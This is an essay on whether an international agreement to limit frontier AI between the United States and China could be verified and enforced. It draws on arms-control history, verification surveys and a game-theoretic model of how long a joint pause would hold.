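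A treaty can do well by one standard and badly by another. The INF Treaty was a modest success as disarmament. It improved stability by removing missiles that could hit their targets within minutes. It also favoured the United States at first, because the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles. That advantage faded as China, which had never signed, built a large force of missiles in the same range, which the treaty barred the United States from doing.

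Between February 2011 and September 2022, the number of deployed warheads counted under New START fell from 1,800 to 1,420 for the United States and rose from 1,537 to 1,549 for Russia. Dodge is right that the United States made the cuts, and the treaty achieved little if its purpose was disarmament or American advantage. But Russia stayed under the cap of 1,550, though by only one warhead in September 2022. Even after it stopped inspections and data exchanges, the State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the limit only slightly. People who wanted stability had hoped for this restraint, although Russia may not have wanted to build more anyway.

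There is no single total of the harm that treaties have prevented. The Montreal Protocol and the 1963 test ban clearly reduced the harms they targeted, and the NPT probably did. SALT I prevented much less, at least as measured by warhead numbers.

### Which of Dodge's claims hold up

The evidence supports Dodge on several points. Trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, rivals often fail to copy American restraint, and governments are slow to punish cheating. Officials do misjudge what the other side fears, as Americans may have done at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024. She is also right that treaties do not reliably make enemies friendlier.

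Countries can sign arms control agreements while they are still enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Relations had improved somewhat by then, but the two governments remained hostile. Gray could call such agreements unimportant, but Dodge blames the ABM Treaty for holding back American missile defence for decades. If she is right, agreements between hostile countries can matter a great deal, whether or not the results are good.

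Dodge also overstates her case when she claims that rivals pay little attention to what the United States does. According to Detinov, Soviet planners spent more on missiles because the Americans had agreed to give up most defences, so they did respond to American policy, though not as Washington had hoped. Dodge also writes that none of America's adversaries reciprocated when it stopped testing nuclear weapons. But Russia and China have not announced a nuclear explosion since the 1990s, although American officials accuse both of small secret ones.

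Her conclusion that the United States would be safer without treaties is the least well supported. She picks cases in which something went wrong, and she cannot show what the Soviet Union would have built without limits. Several of her examples also involve no binding treaty. The United States stopped nuclear testing without ratifying the treaty that bans it, and it withdrew its tanks from Germany unilaterally. In the early 1990s it removed most of its short-range nuclear weapons from Europe under an informal exchange of pledges that nobody could verify. Russia did not fully keep its pledges, though outside estimates suggest it also cut most of its short-range weapons.

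These cases are stronger evidence against unilateral restraint in the hope that a rival will follow than against agreements that each side can verify. In AI policy, they count most against proposals like Kokotajlo's for the United States to restrain itself first, though he can point to China's dependence on American progress, an argument that American officials did not have in the 1990s.

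## Whether an AI agreement could be verified and enforced

Agreements have a better record when each party can check that the others comply. An AI agreement would therefore depend on such verification and on what governments would do about a breach.

In theory, rivals should make such agreements often, because if both arm and neither gains on the other, they have wasted their money. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could dispel the fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. They argue that states refuse to allow this because inspectors would learn too much. This is the transparency-security trade-off that Katzke and Futerman applied to AI.

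### How much monitoring a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman model two states. A watches, and B decides in each period whether to spend money on arming. In a deal, A gives B better terms in their dispute, and B promises not to arm. If A relies on satellites, spies and other methods that need no help from B, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean:

- δ is how much the states value the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
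- λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together gain from having a deal, and so the most that A can offer B for complying.
- k is what one period of arming costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons.
- V is what B could expect if A caught it and the deal collapsed.

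The left side is the reward that B risks by cheating. B loses this reward if its weapons effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if A detects the effort first. The right side is B's expected gain from the weapons, minus their cost.

Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 1 and W − V is 4. The right side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.31. With a 20% chance of detection, the left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.252, so B would cheat and the deal fails. With a 30% chance, the left side is 0.333 and the deal holds. The minimum chance of detection that sustains the deal is about 27%. If W − V were 6, it would rise to about 49%. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive will therefore want much closer monitoring than one that expects it to be only useful.

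### When inspectors learn too much

If satellites and spies are not enough, B can admit inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors at a military base may also learn how to attack it. A deal with inspections must therefore meet a second condition:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

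Here W_A is what A could get by attacking or arming using what its inspectors had learned, and V is what B could expect without a deal. The right side is the total value of what the two states are dividing, now and in the future. The left side is the sum of the value of the current period, what A could get by exploiting the inspections, and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the left side is larger than the right, no division can satisfy both states.

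In the example, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose that without a deal A would get 5 and B would get 4, and that B could expect 8 once armed. Throwing out the inspectors and arming would then be worth 3.91 to B. If inspections raised W_A to 5.5, the left side would be 1 + 4.95 + 3.91 = 9.86, and this condition would hold. If they raised it to 6, the left side would be 10.31, and no deal would be possible. Monitoring must also be good enough to deter secret cheating.

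The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that these would make a deal harder to sustain, because A might punish B for a breach that never happened.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Saddam had reason to fear the inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

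Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies and newspapers could follow their construction, which took years. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, since civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could quickly become soldiers. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain was safe only while other countries did not know this. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

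The trade-off also delayed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers, so the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but then realised it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, for example, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

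These cases make it plausible that the trade-off is common. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that does not mean the trade-off caused all of that arming. They also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections. That seems too strong, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have made this harder.

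Governments sometimes accept the risk. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them slightly more frequent than wars between states. She argues that hostile governments are most willing to accept intrusive inspections when political upheaval makes them unsure what the other side wants. If they are certain that a rival will cheat, they do not bother to negotiate. In 1987 American officials disagreed about whether Mikhail Gorbachev's government meant to cooperate, and that doubt probably made them more willing to sign the INF Treaty.

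### Civilian and military uses

Whether inspectors can do their job also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies. It assesses how easily an outsider can distinguish each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widespread the technology is in the military and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, and doing so reveals more secrets if the technology is widespread.

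Governments can usually manage if they face only one of two problems: a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, or inspections would reveal too much about a country's armed forces. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but countries let inspectors in because such plants reveal little about the rest of their armed forces. Navies are involved in much of a country's military and trade, but naval agreements did not need inspectors because battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships.

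Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone", which includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only arms control agreement they find for these technologies is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could reveal too much.

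Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and conclude that efforts to control it "will face insurmountable challenges". This is convincing for military AI in general, since inspectors would have to read the software to know what it was for, but less so for a limit on the largest training runs. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing bomb material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs, because the production plants are large, few and slow. Much the same is true of advanced chips. But a data centre holds more secrets than a uranium plant, including customers' data and models worth stealing. So inspectors could probably count a country's chips long before they could check everything the chips compute.

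Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build, because outsiders can see the effects. But outsiders see a violation only after it has done damage. Some behaviour also leaves no visible trace. An outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it, so the November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions would be hard to check.

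### What inspectors could observe

Two surveys cover most of the proposed methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes from MIRI's technical team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a country did the computing it reported, that this computing followed the rules, that its known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centres. The weakest part matters most because, if inspectors would catch 95% of three kinds of violation but only 40% of the fourth, a careful violator would choose the fourth.

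| Method | What it observes | What it could miss | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and visits to data centres | How many chips a country has declared, and where | Undeclared chips, and what declared chips compute | The size and location of a country's computing power | Under a year |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | What the chip is doing | Little except location | Two to four years |
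| Security features inside chips | The code and data a chip uses | Activity that flawed features fail to record | Models and code, if the protection fails | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Connections without a tap | Models and data, if the device leaks | Needs development |
| Power meters and similar sensors | The pattern of electricity use | Small jobs, and the purpose of the work | Very little | Needs testing in real data centres |
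| Repeating reported work | Whether a computation happened as described | Work that nobody reported | Code, data and models, unless the test site is secure | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether the chips could work together efficiently on a large training run | Other dangerous uses | Very little | Mostly existing technology |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Projects whose staff stay silent | Trade secrets, if the questions are too broad | Could start soonest |
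| National intelligence | Large sites, communications and human sources | Smaller sites | Only what spies find | Already in use |

The methods that reveal most about AI work generally put the most secrets at risk. To check that a company trained a model as it reported, for instance, inspectors could repeat random parts of the training. They would need the company's code, data and model, and anyone who stole these could eliminate its lead. Baker and colleagues propose running such checks in a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply the computers and make sure they were reliable, while the inspected country would control everything that left the building. The inspectors might learn only whether the company had passed. This follows the same principle as the missile sensor of 1987 and is probably the best way around the trade-off, but it requires computers that both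 sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Power meters expose much less information. During training, chips repeat a cycle of computing intensively and then exchanging results about once a second, so their electricity use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the operator did try, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, hiding a run required roughly two to four times as much computing.

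These results come from simulated electricity data, and other work with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. A meter can detect training but can't show whether it was permitted. If inspectors tested 500 data centres every day, even a 0.1% rate of false alarms would produce one about every two days, and somebody would have to investigate each one without starting a crisis.

Other hardware needs more work. Chips that recorded their own activity could give inspectors the most complete information, but researchers keep finding flaws in such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion. A device next to each chip would be cheaper to replace, and Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one in under two years. *Fingerprinting All AI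 Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to analyse the recordings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that many such mechanisms exist as concepts or early designs, but far fewer are ready to deploy.

Inspectors might also want to test a finished model for dangerous abilities. They would have to confirm that it was the model the company used. Special chip features could help by running the tests without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the tests are immature, so a dangerous model could pass even if inspectors had confirmed it was the one in use.

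If governments needed an agreement soon, they would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras, slow links between chips, and people willing to report violations. Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. That number falls as AI takes over more of the research. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because access can often substitute for missing technology. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, though, a suspicious government will refuse to give more access.

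Several imperfect verification methods can work well together. If three methods each caught half of all violations and failed independently, together they would catch 87.5%. In practice they might all fail at once, for example if a government denied inspectors all access.

### Violations that need fewer chips

Every year, better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, which makes an agreement harder to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which checks would still work as that amount falls. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could continue to monitor declared chips, because they would watch each chip wherever it was. Tracking new chips should also remain possible for some years, because few factories make them.

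The weak point in verification is finding undeclared data centres. Evidence from one public study suggests that satellites can reliably find sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, which use about 10 megawatts, but not much smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Records of who owns AI chips are also incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

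Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 H100s today, and better methods cut that number by two thirds each year, the rate MIRI's draft treaty assumes. The same run would need about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. Verification that was easy when governments signed the agreement could therefore become unreliable within three years.

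For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep any particular ability out of reach forever. They think it could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build such models. This aim is useful but modest, and would not satisfy people who think no defence against superintelligence is possible.

Governments could keep an agreement verifiable for longest by restricting research on better algorithms, as MIRI proposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, from detecting secret projects to monitoring organisations that do high-risk work. But research is much easier to hide than a data centre, and inspectors would have to examine what researchers were working on, which is the information companies and armies most want to protect. Restricting research may therefore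 also involve the worst trade-off between verification and secrecy.

### After inspectors find a violation

Inspectors can report a violation but usually cannot stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, mainly refers suspected breaches to governments through the UN Security Council. Both surveys, like Koopmanschap and Barten, concentrate on detection and leave enforcement largely to others.

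Coe and Vaynman's formula assumes that A always ends the deal when it catches B cheating. If B expects A to respond only half the time, a 30% chance of detection deters B no more than a 15% chance would if A always responded. In the example above, B would then cheat. If B expects no response, even perfect detection adds no deterrence. Syria kept using chemical weapons after inspectors established its guilt because Russia blocked binding sanctions.

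Governments may hesitate to respond to a suspected breach because the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for an explanation and then investigate, demand closer inspections, order a temporary halt at the data centre or impose a partial penalty. It may also be hard to tell whether a company acted without its government's involvement. A government's reporting the breach before foreign inspectors found it would suggest that it was not involved. Publishing evidence from spies could persuade other countries, but the intelligence agency could lose its source.

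Once the United States or China was convinced that the other had cheated, it would have several options, all of them flawed:

- It could resume its own AI development, but that restarts the race and does nothing to make the violator's system safer.
- It could impose sanctions, stop selling chips or withdraw access to shared AI systems. These measures work slowly and hurt a small country more than a large one.
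- It could disable the violator's chips, if the agreement required chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence. This would be fast. But if one government could refuse a licence alone, it could switch off much of a rival's economy, and if both had to agree, the violator could block its own punishment.
- It could sabotage or bomb the data centre, at the risk of war with a nuclear power.

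The licensing problem is another form of the trade-off between transparency and security, because a tool strong enough to enforce the agreement could also be used as a weapon. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such a tool. That could work against a third country if the United States and China agreed, but is much less likely to work when one of them is the violator.

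Detecting a violation helps a country only if it can still respond. If it has dispersed its research teams, or its government spends a year arguing about the evidence, knowing that its rival is pulling ahead will not make it safer. Any response has to take effect before the violator gains a decisive advantage, and faster AI progress leaves less time for that.

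## How a lead and an agreement affect each other

A country that is far ahead has more time to respond if a rival breaks an agreement, so a lead could make an agreement safer to sign. A lead could also prevent an agreement, because the follower would be promising to stay behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that governments' reasons for joining may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading country and the next. Analysts disagree about whether a wide or narrow gap would help.

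### Bargaining from a lead

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress argued that a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage AI risks and more leverage in negotiations. It put the lead at about eight months. Tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and better protection of model weights might at best extend it to more than two years. A country with that much time could wait for good terms while moving computing power into safety research. The institute still wants talks with China now, because it expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually and thinks the lead could be fragile.

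A leader also has things to offer in negotiations. China has mostly asked for chips. In a May article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), Scott Singer (2026) rejects any deal that eases export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety, but he thinks 2026 is a much better time for talks than 2024 was.

If the leader will not sell chips, it can offer to hold back its own AI, though it gives up more by doing so the more likely it is to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might gain by joining an agreement. Suppose the leader values an agreement at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing it or suffering a disaster at 0. If the leader puts the risk of disaster from racing at 25%, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.9, so it should sign. If it puts the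 risk at 10%, racing is worth 1.08, and the follower would have to offer concessions.

Chris McGuire, who ran AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States must widen its lead before it can get a useful agreement. He thinks China will not accept or keep serious limits while it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He therefore wants export controls strict enough to extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would comply because superior American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating. He rejects both letting China catch up and waiting for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. After the September summit, he said that the dialogue and the incident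 channel might be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA.

McGuire explains why China might want a deal at that point, but not why the United States still would. A government that believes it is two years ahead and pulling away may see little reason to limit itself. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win. A wider lead could easily strengthen that belief.

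### Why the follower might refuse

Jake Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap, which is consistent with what Chinese strategists have written. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. To them, a freeze on AI capability would look like another attempt by a great power to protect its advantage.

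McGuire expects China to become more willing once it gives up hope of catching up. A little evidence suggests that some Chinese researchers are close to giving up. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists admired Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese labs had said they might never catch up. But lab leaders who are short of chips have a reason to sound gloomy, and they do not make China's foreign policy.

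Pressure could also backfire if critics are right that export controls push China to develop its own technology. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that earlier American restrictions at least failed to slow China down. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. If Beijing sees an offer to negotiate as weakness, the offer may encourage it to keep racing.

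Other analysts prefer negotiating when the countries' AI capabilities are close. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) argues that as the gap narrows, neither country can safely let the other turn frontier models into weapons without some understanding of where the red lines are. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that the export controls have failed and that the two countries should agree on AI safety, as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons. Countries with similar capabilities also give up similar amounts when they accept the same limit.

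Both sides of this debate can cite the Cold War. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to give up its weapons once a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own. But the two countries signed the partial test ban in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had more launchers on land. A large lead did not rule out every agreement, but limits on the main weapons came only after the follower had roughly caught up. McGuire himself attributes the 1963 treaty to fear after the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, which suggests that shared fear can matter more than the balance of power.

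### How long a leader can stop

How much a lead helps also depends on how much time it buys. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tries to calculate this. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion:

follower's monthly progress = *a* + *δG*

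Here *a* is the progress from its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

In his example the follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The reason is that the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose the gap is 6 units and both countries advance by 1 unit a month. The follower gets 0.2 of that from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so *δ* is about 0.13. When the leader stops, the follower at first continues at 1 unit a month. With half the gap left it has slowed to 0.6, and at the very end it has only its own 0.2. It closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the second half. With a constant *a*, the formula for the whole time is

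catch-up time = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives about 12 months.

Gan's full model also lets computing power grow and AI speed up research. In it, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and calculated the share that would make them consistent. In the simpler version, the same catch-up time would imply a share of 58% with an eight-month lag and 94% with a four-month lag.

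If the example is roughly right, a leader could stop for nearly twice as long as its measured lead and still be ahead. Amodei's warning against slowing by more than the lead would then be too strict, although a leader that used all 12 months would have no margin left.

An agreement would allow a longer pause, because neither country gains on the other while both stop. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts this to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both countries cuts it to 27%, so an agreement adds little in the first year. But with an agreement both countries can keep pausing, and after 24 months the risk falls to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to develop AI better than any human expert somehow ends the danger from the other's project. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

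### Why an agreement weakens with time

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue to build data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. After two years, a country has 16 times as much computing power and can do research four times as fast. If the follower starts cheating at that point, it has the same gap to close as on the first day of the pause but needs only 5.74 months to do so. The leader must discover the breach and restart its own programme within this period, called the response window.

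Each government compares payoffs to decide whether to cheat. Gan sets the payoff at 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 1 for an open race, and 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side fails to answer. A government that catches its rival cheating will restart, because racing is worth 1 and waiting only 0.6. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, its average payoff is therefore 3.2 − 2.2*p*, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

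Inspectors must achieve that 32% within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. The deal is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
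| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 1.50 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

After month 18.9, both governments would rather race than pay for enough inspections, although the visible gap between them has not changed.

### What makes a deal last longer

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time to see how far the date moves.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the deal holds |
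|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Governments need two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower does twice as much of its own research and copies less | 8.0 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
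| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead would be decisive | Never holds |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer, so the agreement is worth more to both countries. They are then less tempted to break it and willing to pay more for inspections, although the research does not slow down a country that cheats.

The more equal two rivals are, the less time they have to respond if one cheats. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the agreement depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other country can no longer respond.

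This supports the case for widening the lead first. Halving diffusion, for instance by blocking distillation, would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. But Gan's example also assumes that both countries expect an equal share of control if the deal collapses into a race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from the deal and has more reason to cheat, and the deal holds only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts less than three months. If the follower instead expects 55%, the deal lasts until month 25.7.

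A lead therefore helps an agreement by giving the leader time, but it makes the deal less attractive to the follower if it also means the leader would probably win a race. McGuire's strategy would have both effects, and Gan does not calculate which would be larger. Conditions for an agreement may be best when the leader is hard to catch but its lead would do little to decide the outcome.

### How far to trust the dates

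The finding that growing computing power shortens the response window seems solid, as long as a cheat can use the extra chips. The dates are much less certain, because Gan chose the cost of monitoring himself and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. He calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

The results change a lot when the game uses the higher risks from the paper's own simulation. A race is then so dangerous that a government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than resume racing. Its threat to resume isn't credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where unrestrained development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement offers so little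 benefit that it lasts only a few days. An agreement needs governments that fear a race enough to give something up to avoid it, but not so much that they would never start one.

The example may also make the follower too weak. The follower does its own research as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. The estimate that American labs have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs would give China about 6%, enough to run its own research at a quarter of the American speed. In the closest case that Gan works out, at 27%, the response window starts at 9.1 months and the deal fails after month 8.

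On the other hand, he treats the leader as having lost its lead once a cheating follower passes the frozen frontier. In his simulation, however, a leader that waited out the full three-year pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI better than any human expert, because the follower's own research is so slow. If only that goal matters, cheating gives the follower no decisive advantage.

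Monitoring in the model costs money but exposes no secrets, so the model leaves out the transparency-security trade-off. If the secrets lost were worth as much as the money spent, the cost would effectively double, and no deal would be possible even on the first day. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

Finally, deterring cheating is a low standard. With a 32% chance of detection, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted to catch nine out of ten attempts would need six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost more than three times what the deal is worth. Even when a deal can hold, each country will race if it expects the other to.

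### A five-year pause

Plan A's pause would run for five years, from 2035 to 2040. With Gan's starting numbers, governments would stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring less than a third of the way through. Neither of his main remedies would make the deal last all five years on its own. Shared safety research extends it to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 37 when his equations are applied to a five-year pause. His own example gives month 31.8, but only because its pause lasts three years, and by then too little time is left for a cheat to catch up before the pause ends.

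The deal would last almost to the end of the five years only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what he assumes. By then the response window would be about 1.2 months, so a government that took a month to decide would have almost no time left to act.

Plan A differs from Gan's example in ways that should help. In the example, the cheat runs its normal research programme in secret, whereas Plan A expects inspectors to leave it very few chips. Joint control of new chips could also slow the growth that shortens the window. Better algorithms could still help a hidden project, especially if research were public. The pause in Gan's example also comes at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering but cannot yet match the best experts, so his dates do not apply directly to Plan A.

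*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit by how long a skilled team would need to break out, instead of freezing AI at a certain level of capability. That would protect the response window, but the limit would have to get stricter as chips accumulated and methods improved. Governments might have to remove chips or give up models they were already using, which would be harder to negotiate than a freeze.
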